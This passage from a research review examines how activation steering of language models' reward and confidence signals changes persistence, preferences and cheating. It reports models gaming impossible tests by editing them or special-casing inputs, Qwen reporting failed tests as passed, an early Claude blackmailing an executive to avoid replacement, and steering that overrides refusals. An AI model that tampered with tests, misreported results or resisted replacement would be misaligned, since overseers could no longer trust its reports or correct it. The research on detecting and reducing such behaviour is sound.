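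These results are a reason to be cautious about choosing neurons by the size of a probe's weights, as Xu's team did. The value neurons passed the basic test because removing them had a large effect. It is still uncertain whether that effect came from the information about success that the probe used or from something else in the same neurons.

A model may also contain a good estimate of success and not act on it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a probe to judge the intermediate answers a model reaches while reasoning. The models often kept reasoning after finding the right answer. When a program used the probe to decide when to stop, the models wrote 24% fewer tokens with no loss of performance, so they had not made full use of the information the probe detected. Similarly, an invoice agent's activations could indicate that its repair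 is broken while the agent reports success.

Steering provides better evidence that a model uses an estimate, though its effects may be one-way. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that steering along a confidence direction changes how likely a model is to reconsider an answer, but steering along a direction for commitment to an answer does not effectively change the model's stated confidence. If one general estimate of success controlled both behaviours, steering along either direction should change both.

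### The interventions that remain

Neither Demircan's team nor Xu's tried to raise a language model's expectation of reward. The table compares their work with the three steering targets in the invoice example.

| Target | What the researchers did | What neither study tried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the present state | Xu and colleagues zeroed value neurons. | Raising the estimate and measuring persistence or cheating |
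| Value of one option | Demircan's team found features that track the values of actions, but did not change them directly. | Raising the value of a bad option to see whether the model chooses it |
| Prediction error | Demircan and colleagues zeroed the feature in layer 34 and forced it to be negative. | Raising the error after a chosen action to see whether the model learns to prefer that action |

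Xu and colleagues write that a natural next step is to steer the value neurons they identified. Jiang and colleagues have already steered along their value axis, but they derived that axis with a different method, so their results do not show what raising the value neurons' activations would do.

The two-step task would be a good way to test the effect of raising a prediction error. An experimenter could strengthen the feature each time Llama takes the worse route, repeat this for several rounds, and then stop. If the feature acts as a prediction error, Llama should keep choosing the worse route more often for at least a while after the steering stops. If the steering merely disrupts the model, its choices should become more random without favouring that route. The experimenter could then add a move that changes the recorded score without earning points, to test whether the same false error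 can teach Llama to tamper.

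## Does steering change what a model chooses, or only how long it persists?

Demircan's and Xu's teams removed or reversed signals that seemed to carry expected reward. Jiang and colleagues both raised and lowered such a signal, the value axis, in Qwen3-8B while the model solved problems. In a separate test, they applied steering only at the words that named one option, to see whether the model would pick it.

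### Building the value axis

Jiang's team had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, play the 300 games that produced the axis while imitating Qwen's style. Games Qwen played itself were noisy, and using Opus let the researchers decide when the player would discover the rule. Each game used three to eight Wikipedia paragraphs and one of 50 rules, such as including a semicolon or naming a gemstone. The player had up to five attempts at each paragraph and followed wrong theories until a randomly chosen paragraph, where it found the rule. After that, it satisfied the rule on its first attempt at every paragraph. A program or a separate call to Opus checked each attempt, so the +1s and −1s were accurate.

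The axis compares the words before and after the player meets the rule, in the first paragraph after the discovery. On 25 new rules, it separated the two sets of words with an AUROC above 0.95. (AUROC is a longer name for AUC, the measure that Xu's team used, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

This test leaves some doubt about what the axis measures. By that paragraph the player has already written down the correct rule, so a textbook estimate of success should be high before the player types the dash. If the estimate only rises from 0.95 to 1, the axis mainly distinguishes an unmet requirement from a met one. The words after the dash also come later in the paragraph, so an axis that tracked position could do well on this test.

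Tests outside the game make position an unlikely explanation. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen attempt 455 questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and asked whether it thought its answers were correct. Readings taken just before it replied separated confident from unconfident cases with an AUROC above 0.75. Of 4,550 attempts, 1,584 contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "I made a mistake". These attempts had lower readings on average than others of similar length, and the reading dropped sharply just before the phrase.

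Correct solutions to 225 LeetCode programming puzzles also scored higher on the axis than altered copies did. The gap was largest when the researchers shuffled the lines (1.05 standard deviations) and next largest when they replaced the variable names with single letters (0.69). Real bugs produced a smaller gap than either. Renaming variables doesn't break a program, so the axis partly reflects how orderly the code looks. A tidy but broken repair to the invoice function might score higher than a messy one that works.

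### Steering on mathematics and code

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers added it to the activations at layer 21, on both the question's tokens and the model's own. They gave Qwen 400 partly finished AIME solutions and asked ten times for each whether the answer would be correct. Qwen said "yes" more often when they raised value and less often when they lowered it. The effects reversed when they asked whether the answer would be incorrect, so the steering was not simply promoting the word "yes".

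They then steered Qwen through whole AIME solutions. Raising value reduced the share of attempts that contained a backtracking phrase such as "Actually", and lowering value increased it. This is an indirect measure, because a model can write such a phrase without changing anything, or recheck its work without writing one. On the LeetCode puzzles, raising value produced fewer lines of code, fewer comments and fewer type hints (labels for the kind of data a function handles). Lowering value produced longer programs with rambling comments.

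More explanation did not necessarily mean better code. In one puzzle, the program must decide whether sorting parts of one string can turn it into another. The unsteered and high-value versions used the same method, but the high-value version left out the type hints. The low-value version used a different method and justified it in a long comment. All three gave the wrong answer for turning "ba" into "ab", which takes a single sort.

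*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* measures the size of such effects in three 32-billion-parameter models. The researchers stopped each model after it proposed an answer, asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ones. When they added this vector at the end of a proposed answer, the chance that the next word would signal backtracking fell by 22 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model. When they subtracted it, the chance rose by 36 to 42 points.

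Longer steering changed how much work the models did. When the researchers steered towards confidence from a mid-solution answer onwards, the models wrote 1,323 fewer tokens on average and proposed an answer about four fewer times. Steering away from confidence added 2,511 tokens and nearly five proposals. In about 87% of unsteered attempts, the model proposed no more than one distinct answer, although it proposed an answer about eight times on average. Much of the work that steering removed was therefore repeated checking of the same answer, and accuracy barely changed.

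Raising confidence from the first token was riskier. The accuracy of one model, Olmo 3 32B, fell from 80.8% to 75.8% on the 2026 AIME, and by an average of 2.3 points over five sets of questions. When the researchers waited 5,000 tokens before steering, its AIME accuracy was 79.2%. They suggest that early confidence stops a model from reconsidering steps that the rest of the solution depends on.

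### Persisting, backtracking, giving up and refusing

A confident model may persist with its approach but spend less time on the task. A textbook agent would do this if it could hand in its work at any time. Suppose the invoice agent gives its repair a 0.7 chance of passing the final tests. Another round of checks would raise the chance to 0.85 but take time worth 0.1 in reward. Checking is then worth 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75, which is more than 0.7, so the agent checks. If an experimenter raises its estimate to 0.95, checking can be worth at most 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the agent hands in the repair. The same increase makes it less attractive to return the task unfinished for a fixed reward of 0.2. A higher estimate should therefore reduce both checking and giving up.

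The mathematics experiments test only the prediction about checking. The model gets no reward for returning a problem unsolved. When Jiang and colleagues repeated their tests at other layers, they counted backtracking only in attempts that produced an answer, so those results would exclude any attempt in which the model gave up.

| Behaviour | What the invoice agent would do | Who measured it |
| --- | --- | --- |
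| Persisting with an approach | Continue with the same repair | Jiang and colleagues inferred it from reduced backtracking |
| Backtracking | Question the repair, then check or rewrite it | Jiang and colleagues counted attempts with telltale phrases; *On the Interplay* also counted proposed answers |
| Giving up | Return the task unfinished | Neither study |
| Refusing | Decline the task at the start | Han and colleagues, using the maze vectors |

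A shorter solution could come from resignation as well as from confidence. *On the Interplay* describes unsteered models that remarked on how long they had spent, then settled for an answer they did not sound sure of.

Persistence may work differently in agents with tools. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports attempts to steer five traits, including persistence, in a model that could act or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were requests for help. The persistence vector had the weakest effect of the five, and the researchers classed it as a failure. Its probe was also the weakest, so a poor vector may explain the result. Even so, the result means that a model's reduced use of "Wait" in a mathematics problem is a poor guide to whether an agent would keep trying after its tools fail.

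### Training a preference for a word

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether training could change value without steering. They trained 50 versions of Qwen3-8B, each to prefer one word, such as "grapefruit", over the other items in a list. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. After training, the models picked their preferred word 88% of the time, up from 27%.

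The researchers then supplied each item in turn as the model's answer and took the value-axis reading on it. The preferred word had the highest reading in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%, which was close to chance. The increase also appeared in ordinary sentences, where the reading rose about 25 times as much on the preferred word as on other words. Training ten models to avoid a word had a smaller effect. The avoided word had the lowest reading in 27.3% of trials, up from 21.9%.

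These results also suggest that the value axis does not determine the choice. The models picked the preferred word in 88% of trials, but it had the highest reading in only 36.2%, so in at least half of all trials they picked it even though another item had a higher reading. Training evidently also made the word more likely in some other way.

A preferred word could also affect unrelated work. Jiang's team told 20 of the models to use their preferred word when naming parts of a LeetCode solution. The solutions had fewer lines, comments and type hints, as they did when the researchers steered towards high value. Words the models had learned to avoid had the opposite effect, and other words had little effect. In one example, a model trained to prefer "vase" wrote a short, uncommented program to work out when the last ant would walk off a plank, and the program confused the ants walking left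 with those walking right. With the word "candle", the program for the same puzzle had comments and calculated the times correctly.

Using a preferred word may have raised the models' value estimates, which made them explain less. Alternatively, the models may have learned to give the preferred word as a complete answer, so the word became a cue for brevity. The researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by subtracting the value axis while a model uses its preferred word. If a higher value estimate causes the shorter code, the model should start explaining again.

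Other kinds of training also changed the value readings. After Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen on school mathematics, its readings rose on new questions of the same kind but not on a harder mathematics set. They also examined a Llama-based model that other researchers had trained to recognise tests by a fictional evaluation company. Its readings were higher on coding questions that seemed to come from the company than on those that seemed to come from ordinary users. The original model did not show this difference. The team suggests that the model may associate evaluation with reward, or that evaluations may have clearer criteria for success.

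### Steering the options

In the untrained Qwen3-8B, Jiang and colleagues steered the tokens of one word in the user's list and counted how often the model picked that word. When they steered along the value axis, the model picked it most often near zero steering, about 38% of the time, and less often as they steered further in either direction.

They then tried a vector they call the boundary axis. They built it by taking activations on the paragraph just after the first +1 and subtracting those on the paragraph before it, in which the player discovers the rule. Steering a word along this axis raised the rate at which Qwen chose it from 37.7% to 44.1%. Qwen's choices could therefore respond to steering on an option's words, yet steering along the value axis did not make the option more popular with the same model, words and task.

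The readings after preference training show a similar difference. In ten of the trained models, the preferred word scored highest on the value axis slightly more often when it appeared in the user's list (20.2%, up from 19.3%), but much more often when it appeared as the model's answer (35.9%, up from 24.1%). Readings on the boundary axis rose in both places. The team interprets the boundary axis as representing how good something is, and the value axis as representing the model's confidence in its own course, which it has not yet chosen when it reads the list.

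*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports larger effects with emotion vectors. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To get each vector, they averaged the activations for one emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed components that were common in neutral text. They then had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

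The researchers next applied each of 35 emotion vectors, at a dose of 0.5, to the words that named half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would be chosen 77% of the time after gaining 212 points and 15% of the time after losing 303. Neither change would normally close the gap of nearly 800 points between formatting tables and fraud. The more closely a vector's reading had tracked the model's preferences before steering, the more steering with that vector tended to shift those preferences (r = 0.85).

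Sofroniew's team recorded which activity the model said it would prefer, without requiring the model to carry it out. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Google's Gemma 3 27B choose between two tasks and complete the one it chose. They gave each task a score that explained Gemma's choices and trained a probe to predict the scores from activations. They then used the probe's direction to steer Gemma toward one task and away from the other. The chance that Gemma did the task they steered toward rose from about 1% at a dose of −0.06 to about 99% at +0.06. Steering with a random vector had no effect.

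Steering only one of the two tasks worked less well. When both were harmless, steering against a task could reliably stop the model from choosing it, but steering toward a task made that choice only slightly more likely, perhaps because the model already valued most of these tasks highly. The direction also worked when the prompt had Gemma play a different character, including an evil one. With the evil character, harmful tasks had higher readings along the direction than harmless ones, the reverse of the usual order, so how attractive a task appears depends on the role the model is playing. Gilg and colleagues found that the same direction could also override Gemma's refusals of harmful requests, so attractiveness may affect refusal as well as choice. They found no comparable change in choices when they steered the larger Qwen-3.5-122B.

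### Choices after the steering has stopped

Steering might make an option's words more attractive only while it is active. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether the effect lasts. They wrote conversations in which a model describes six visits to each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They made a steering vector by contrasting passages about pleasant states, such as relief, with passages about unpleasant ones, such as dread. They added this vector while the model read the visits to one zone, then stopped steering and asked the model where it wanted to continue.

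The model had written all the descriptions without steering, so the visible text was identical in every condition. More positive steering still made the steered zone more attractive in five of seven models, and random vectors had much smaller effects. Qwen3-14B showed the effect, but Qwen3-32B did not show it reliably. Neither did Gemma 3 27B, even though Gilg's team could shift its choices almost completely. So if one vector and one procedure fail to change a model's choices, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent how attractive its options are.

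The effect did not depend on whose experience the steering had altered. When the text described a person called Maya visiting the zones, steering during her visits shifted three models' choices about as much as steering during their own. The steering also changed the models' predictions about someone who had never been to either zone. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the steering mainly makes the place seem good or bad, as the boundary axis seemed to do for words.

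In the OLMo 2 family, the effect was small in the base model and grew mainly during preference training, although the vector itself hardly changed. Preference training may therefore teach a model to choose according to a representation it already has. The value axis might lack a similar link to how a model chooses from a user's list.

### Separating the three interventions

In the textbook agent, raising the value estimate for one option makes the agent more likely to choose it. Raising the value axis for one option did not have this effect in Qwen, which is evidence that the axis does not represent the value of each available option. The axis fits better with an estimate of the value of the model's current course, because raising it made Qwen more confident in its answer and less likely to backtrack, whatever the answer was.

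Another possible explanation is the layer at which the researchers steered. In Gemma, which has 62 layers, Gilg and colleagues could read preferences best at layer 32 but change choices most at layer 23, and the effect was concentrated between layers 17 and 26. Jiang and colleagues did most of their steering at layer 21 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, more than halfway through the model. By then, the model may already have compared the words in the list. But steering the boundary axis did change choices at layer 19, so a difference of only two layers would have to matter a great deal. Steering both axes at each layer would settle this.

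The vectors that did change choices may not represent expected reward either. "Blissful" makes an activity seem pleasant, and Gemma's preference direction summarises what the model tends to choose, whatever the reason. An estimate of reward should respond to a stated payoff, so if an experimenter offered 10 points for one task and 2 for another, then swapped the amounts, the reading on each task should change accordingly.

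Raising the invoice agent's confidence could make it finish whatever task it has already begun, whether or not the task is honest, while making the words "delete the failing test" more attractive could lead it to start deleting the test.

None of these experiments steered the prediction error. The zone experiment comes closest, because a signal during earlier visits affected a later choice, but the model can attend directly to its stored activations from those visits, so it need not have learned from an error. A version of Steinberg's rat experiment could distinguish these explanations. The experimenter would first pair one zone's name with positive steering until the model reliably preferred it, and then add a second name to the same steered visits. If the model learns from prediction errors, the second name should become only slightly more attractive, because the first already predicts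 the positive signal. If steering just leaves a trace on any text present during it, both names should become more attractive.

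## Does steering change how often a model cheats?

A model that loses confidence in a mathematics problem can only check its work again or settle for an answer, but a coding agent that can edit its own tests can also cheat. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tested whether changing task badness, their signal that a task is going badly, changes how often a model cheats. Other researchers have steered emotions, beliefs about who will mark the work, and the tendency to cheat. Each kind of steering changed how often at least one model cheated, but it is doubtful that any worked by changing the reward the model expected.

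### Tasks with no honest solution

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the instructions. In one task, the model must write a function that counts the integers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. For the range 10 to 20 and the divisor 3, the correct count is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test requires 3. Other tasks keep the original test and add a second that requires a different result for the same input, so an ordinary function cannot pass both.

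The instructions forbid changing the tests and tell the model to stop and explain if the tests are flawed, so a model that passes flawed tests has broken the instructions. Some models tampered by editing the tests. Others wrote a special answer for the tested input, like the lookup table in the invoice example. A few returned an object that counts as equal to anything, which is arguably also tampering because it interferes with the comparison that produces the score.

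Even without steering, cheating depended heavily on the setting. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time under the strictest. On a harder set, letting models submit again after a failure raised the average rate from 33% to 38%. When Zhong and colleagues let GPT-5 stop and call for a human, its rate on those harder tasks fell from 54% to 9%, though the same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

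These models date from 2025, but newer ones still differ widely. *Aleval: Do Language Models Lie About Reward Hacking* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the tests on 92.2% of 103 impossible tasks and GPT-5.4 on 80.6%, compared with 3.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini and GPT acknowledged what they had done in every case, which the researchers take as a sign that they misunderstood the task and were not trying to deceive anyone. ImpossibleBench gives the same score to a model that edits a test because it thinks the user would want the mistake fixed as to one that edits it to avoid failing.

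### The rise before a cheat

Fischl-Lanzoni's team built task badness separately for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Google's Gemma-4-31B, using 1,774 everyday stories that contained no cheating.

To check the result, they showed each model a failed test run and a sentence reporting how many times the repair had failed and how many seconds the tests had taken. Task badness rose with the number of failures and levelled off at about ten. It did not rise comparably with the number of seconds, so the vector was not simply responding to big numbers. In Qwen, the task-badness vector promoted words such as "unable" and "can only", and suppressed words such as "confirm" and "ready". The desperation vector promoted words for feelings, such as "panic".

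The researchers then compared 48 runs in which Qwen cheated on ImpossibleBench with 48 in which it did not. They lined up the cheating runs at the first edit to the tests, and the others at a matching turn. In the cheating runs, task badness rose from about 3.8% of the residual stream's length to 6.1% over the ten turns before the edit, compared with a rise of 0.2 points in the honest runs. The two groups began to separate about five turns before the edit, and task badness fell again afterwards.

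No particular level of the signal set off a cheat. Of the runs in which Qwen never cheated, 73% reached the level at which other runs cheated. The change within a run was more informative. In 85% of cheating runs, the signal was higher in the last three turns before the edit than it had been ten to twenty turns earlier. The size of this rise separated cheating runs from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.77, which means that when a cheating run is paired with an honest one, the honest run has the larger rise about a quarter of the time. The researchers already knew the turn at which each cheat happened, so a live monitor would probably do worse.

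Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues interpret the signal as pressure that makes cheating more likely. But Qwen may already have been considering an edit during those five turns, and the plan to cheat could have raised the signal. Steering can test whether the signal also influences cheating.

### Lowering and raising task badness

The researchers steered Qwen at layer 51 on two impossible tasks from Astropy, a software library for astronomers. On the first task, Qwen cheated in 97% of runs without steering. Subtracting the task badness vector at a dose of 0.125 reduced this to 83%, and doubling the dose to 0.25 reduced it to 39%. The rate fell to 10% when the dose was 0.375, and to 0% at the highest dose, 0.5. On the second task, Qwen cheated in 41% of runs without steering. Adding the vector raised this to 75% at a dose of 0.125 and 87% at 0.25.

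At the dose that produced the 0%, Qwen often mistook failed tests for passed ones, so that result isn't evidence of honesty. The 39% is more informative because, at that dose, Qwen's scores on four general benchmarks stayed within two points of normal, and among runs without a cheat, 99% of its replies to a rejection pointed out that the tests contradicted each other. It kept submitting honest repairs anyway, until it ran out of submissions. When the researchers added task badness at 0.25, Qwen noticed the contradiction just as often but gave up on honest repairs sooner, and it wrote more about frustration and failure. At both doses, it gave the same kind of excuse for editing the test, such as that the test contained a typo.

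Steering also changed when Qwen cheated. Without steering, the median cheat came at turn 45. With task badness lowered by 0.25, the median was turn 62 among runs that still included a cheat. Part of the improvement may therefore be delay. If each run offered ten equal and independent chances to cheat, a 97% cheating rate would correspond to about a 30% risk at each chance, and a 39% rate to about 5%. With fifty chances at the lower risk, the agent would still cheat in 92% of runs. Real chances are neither equal nor independent, but a limit on submissions can make an agent that would cheat later look honest.

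The doses were also much larger than any natural change. The rise before a cheat was about 2.3% of the residual stream's length, or roughly a tenth of the 0.25 dose. If each equal increase in dose multiplied the odds of cheating on the second task by the same factor, a rise of that size would lift the rate from 41% to about 48%. The natural signal might have more influence than this, since it appears in many layers and the researchers steered only one. Even so, they conclude that it probably explains only part of the cheating that occurs without steering.

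### What else lowers cheating

Almost any large change to a model's activations might disrupt cheating, so the researchers subtracted several other vectors on the first task, each at a dose of 0.25.

| Vector subtracted | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| None | 97% |
| Random vector | No change |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Hard but progressing | 77% |
| Task part of task badness | 70% |
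| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Mood part of task badness | 33% |

Subtracting the nostalgia vector prevented cheating in 14% of runs, even though nostalgia has no obvious connection with failing tests. A random vector is therefore too lenient a control for this experiment. Compared with nostalgia, the vectors for impossible tasks and for difficult tasks that are still progressing had very little effect. This fits Qwen's behaviour at the moderate dose, where it still recognised that the tests were impossible but cheated less. Subtracting only the mood part of the task-badness vector, a blend of negative emotions, reduced cheating at least as much as subtracting the whole vector.

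Task badness had an advantage over desperation only when the researchers subtracted the vectors. When they added the vectors at 0.25 on the second task, the model cheated in 87% of runs with task badness and 83% with desperation.

### Mixed results in GPT-OSS and Gemma

GPT-OSS could solve a programming problem honestly or call a forbidden function that returned the answer. Without steering, it called the function in 18.7% of runs. Subtracting task badness lowered this to 11.1% at a dose of 0.05 and to 4.0% at 0.10, but adding it at 0.05 did not increase cheating (16.5%).

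One of two random vectors worked even better, reducing the cheating rate to 1 run in 146, while the other left it at 18.7%. The more effective vector also tripled the length of the model's output and raised honest solutions to 60%. The model apparently cheated less because it thought for longer and found the answer. Under the rule the researchers set before the experiment, the reduction from steering with task badness therefore does not count as specific to the task badness vector. The readings don't link task badness specifically to cheating either, because in GPT-OSS it was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that ended in a cheat.

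Gemma's results on ImpossibleBench were closer to Qwen's. Gemma cheated in 42% of unsteered runs and in 56% when the researchers added the task badness vector at 0.06. Subtracting that vector reduced the rate to 31% at 0.06 and 20% at 0.12. A random vector made no significant difference, even when scaled so that Gemma's activations naturally varied as much along it as along the task badness vector. Subtracting the desperation vector reduced cheating only at the larger dose, to 28%.

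On a second test, CheatBench, steering had no clear effect. Gemma had to write a business document for a client, and a reviewer rejected every version and showed where to find a competitor's document. Opening that document and copying from it counted as cheating, although the instructions did not forbid it. Gemma cheated 35% of the time without steering, 32% with task badness subtracted at 0.06 and 43% with it added. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that task badness drives only intentional cheating, and that Gemma may not have regarded opening the competitor's document as a violation.

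This is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish it. With 100 runs in each condition, the true effect of adding the vector could be anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 21, and the 14-point rise on ImpossibleBench is well within that range. The researchers also did not test CheatBench at 0.12, the dose that had worked best on ImpossibleBench. In most runs with cheating, the model first cheated after one rejection or none, before failures could accumulate, which is a better reason to doubt that pressure was responsible.

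### Desperation and calm in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one task, Claude had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. Claude then noticed that all the lists in the tests shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that worked only for such lists, which is reward hacking without tampering. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose after each failure, spiked when Claude considered the shortcut, and subsided once the tests passed.

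Across a set of similar tasks, adding the "calm" vector reduced reward hacking, while adding the "desperate" vector increased it, from 5% to 70% according to Jhaveri and colleagues.

Other emotions had less predictable effects. In a separate test, an early version of Claude had the chance to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and did so 22% of the time. Adding desperation raised the rate, and so did subtracting nervousness, perhaps because a nervous character hesitates before doing something drastic. Adding moderate anger also increased blackmail, but adding a lot of anger led Claude to reveal the executive's affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Making a model's emotional state generally more pleasant therefore doesn't reliably improve its behavior.

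### Belief in an automated grader

In September 2026, researchers steered Qwen3.6-27B along a vector pointing from human marking towards automated marking, a distinction with no obvious connection to failure. To find the vector, they wrote 270 pairs of prompts that were identical except that one said a script would check the answer and the other said a person would read it. They then took the difference in activations between the two versions.

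Steering towards the script made Qwen behave worse on several tests. One was School of Reward Hacks, a set of requests with marking instructions that are easy to exploit, such as rewarding a feature that does not improve the answer. The researchers measured each answer's score under those instructions and its real quality. In a follow-up test, the gap between the two was 5 points when steering towards a person at a dose of 0.3 and 32 when steering towards a script. With a random vector, the gap was 17 and 14 points.

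A second test used real programming tasks. The researchers had accidentally left later versions of each project, including the correct fix, where Qwen could find them. Qwen tried to look up these versions in 6 of 100 runs when steered towards a person, 11 without steering and 15 when steered towards a script. In a game against a strong chess program, steering towards a person made Qwen much more likely to play fairly, but steering towards a script did not clearly increase cheating.

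The prompts had varied both the grader and the criterion, because the script checked whether an answer was correct while the person judged its general quality. In the follow-up test, which varied them separately, the gap on School of Reward Hacks rose from 8 to 30 points when only the grader changed and from 11 to 16 when only the criterion changed.

The researchers suspect that the vector changes the character Qwen is playing, perhaps to one that treats the task as a game to win. Reward expectation could explain more cheating, since a textbook agent might well value tampering more if it expected a script to mark its work, because a script is less likely than a person to notice a shortcut. But the same vector also made Qwen more willing to let a person die in a fictional office scenario, which no marking script would have rewarded.

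Greater persistence also didn't always come with less cheating. Subtracting task badness had made Qwen try for longer and cheat less, but steering it towards the automated grader made it take more turns on programming tasks and try to cheat more often. A persistent agent may use the extra turns to fix its work or to look for the answer.

### Steering against cheating itself

The vectors so far came from texts without cheating. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used 103 records of Qwen3.5-27B working on ImpossibleBench, 42 of which contained a successful hack. Another language model marked the passages in which Qwen moved towards a hack and those in which it explicitly declined one. For each kind, the researchers computed a vector by comparing those passages with the rest of the run. They scaled both vectors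 to length 1, giving **a** for hacking and **b** for declining, and subtracted one from the other:

u = (a − b) / |a − b|

The vectors **a** and **b** had a cosine similarity of 0.35, so they had a good deal in common. Both kinds of passage tend to come late in a stretch of reasoning, when Qwen is about to act. The researchers suspect the shared part includes pressure to finish the task. Subtracting the vectors removes the shared part, because (a − b)·(a + b) = |a|² − |b|² = 1 − 1 = 0. The vector u therefore distinguishes an agent about to cheat from one about to decline, though both may be under the same pressure.

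The researchers also limited how much they changed. With a method called activation capping, they left Qwen alone unless its activations went too far towards hacking:

h becomes h − max(0, p − τ)u

Here p is how far the activation vector h extends along u, and τ is the limit. If τ is 5, the method subtracts 2 when p is 7 and does nothing when p is 3.

Without steering, Qwen cheated on 27% of the impossible tasks and solved 75% of the original versions. Capping reduced cheating to 3% or less without a significant loss of ability. The best result came from a vector that the researchers trained directly to make honest sentences more likely and hacking sentences less likely. When they added it to every token of Qwen's reasoning, cheating fell to 0% and Qwen solved 82% of the original tasks.

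Adding a page of principles against reward hacking to the prompt did nearly as well, reducing cheating to 2%. Meek and colleagues expect such instructions to lose their effect in long runs, but the principles are a much simpler remedy and a strong baseline. The vector u also affected behavior other than reward hacking. When Qwen wrote stories in which a character had to answer an awkward question, steering towards hacking made the character lie more often.

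Direct steering can prevent more honest solutions than cheats. *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California, San Diego, reports a similar experiment in which a coding model cheated on 7.8% of 103 tasks. Subtracting a cheating vector while the model read the prompt reduced the cheating rate to 3.8%, and subtracting it throughout reduced the rate to 1.0%. Honest solutions fell from 23.3% to 12.6% and 13.5%, respectively.

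Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, trained a small network to recognise commitment to an exploit from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, before that model had learned to cheat. They collected the activations by running GPT-OSS-20B on another model's examples of coding with and without an exploit, including some that considered the exploit and rejected it. They then applied the network to a version of GPT-OSS that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. When they steered this version's activations to lower the network's score, detected hacking fell from 37.5% to 0%. The model kept all its honest, correct answers, but more of its runs ended without any answer.

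### Whether this is reward expectation

These experiments change at least three different things. Task badness seems to alter the pressure that builds up after failure. The automated-grading vector alters how the model interprets its situation, and can do so before any failure. Meek's vector acts on the choice between cheating and declining. All three can reduce cheating, but that doesn't show they share a mechanism, and Meek's vector was constructed in a way that leaves out much of the pressure that task badness may contain.

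An agent that maximises expected reward would cheat less if it expected more from honest work. But when the researchers lowered task badness by 0.25, Qwen kept submitting honest repairs while still writing that no honest repair could pass. A repair that is expected to fail is worthless to an agent that cares only about passing the tests. The steering might have raised an internal estimate of success that Qwen's writing did not reflect, but the near-zero similarity between task badness and the value axis does not support this.

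Adding task badness is easier to reconcile with reward expectation. It could lower the estimated value of another honest repair but not of editing the test, making the edit the better option. Giving Qwen the exit that Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5, which would let it hand the task to a human at any time, would help test this. If task badness lowers the estimated value of everything Qwen might still try, including the edit, Qwen should take the exit more often and cheat less. If it lowers only the value of honest repairs, Qwen should both take the exit and edit the tests more often. If it specifically pushes Qwen towards cheating, Qwen should edit the tests more often and ignore the exit.

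Jhaveri and colleagues cite a result that is hard to explain by expected reward. Steering models along a "pain" direction raised the rate at which they chose to harm a user from 0–4% of trials to 25–75%, even when the harmful option offered them nothing. A fear vector of the same strength did not have this effect. If a state like pain can make a model more likely to cause harm when it gains nothing, a state like task badness might make it more likely to cheat without changing what it expects to get from cheating.

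When Qwen edited a test in the ImpossibleBench experiments, it tampered with the measure of success but not with a training reward. Its weights stayed fixed, so a passed test changed only the text it read next. Ustaomeroglu and Qu steered GPT-OSS, which had been trained with the test program's result as its reward. During that training, the model could get the reward by ending the program with a success code or altering the test report. It almost never did this at first, but did it often after 360 steps of reinforcement learning. When the researchers used their network to guide the same training, hacking stayed near zero for twice as long, and the model passed more tests without hacking than it did after ordinary training. Both results fit Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever behaviour earned it.

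## Can a raised estimate take the place of success?

At the highest strength tested, steering against task badness stopped Qwen3.6-27B from cheating altogether. But an agent that believes it has passed a test has no reason to cheat on it, so raising the model's estimate of success could stop the cheating by making it wrongly believe it has passed.

Raising the estimate before the test should not be enough to cause this. Suppose the invoice agent gives its repair a 50% chance of being right, and a failed test divides the odds by 100. Its estimate falls to about 1%. If steering had first raised the estimate to 95%, the failure would still lower it to about 16%. Steering that continues after the failure could have a larger effect. If it multiplies the odds by 1,000, the 1% becomes 91%, and the agent carries on as though the test had passed. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues steered Qwen throughout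 its own turns, including the replies it wrote after seeing its test results.

### Failed tests reported as passed

When the researchers subtracted task badness at a dose of 0.5, in 13 of 20 runs Qwen repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even right after a tool reported a failure. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. In one reply, Qwen copied the test program's results line, where a dot marks a pass and an F marks a failure. It picked out the F and wrote that this "confirms" the test had passed.

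Qwen also became less likely to point out that the tests contradicted each other.

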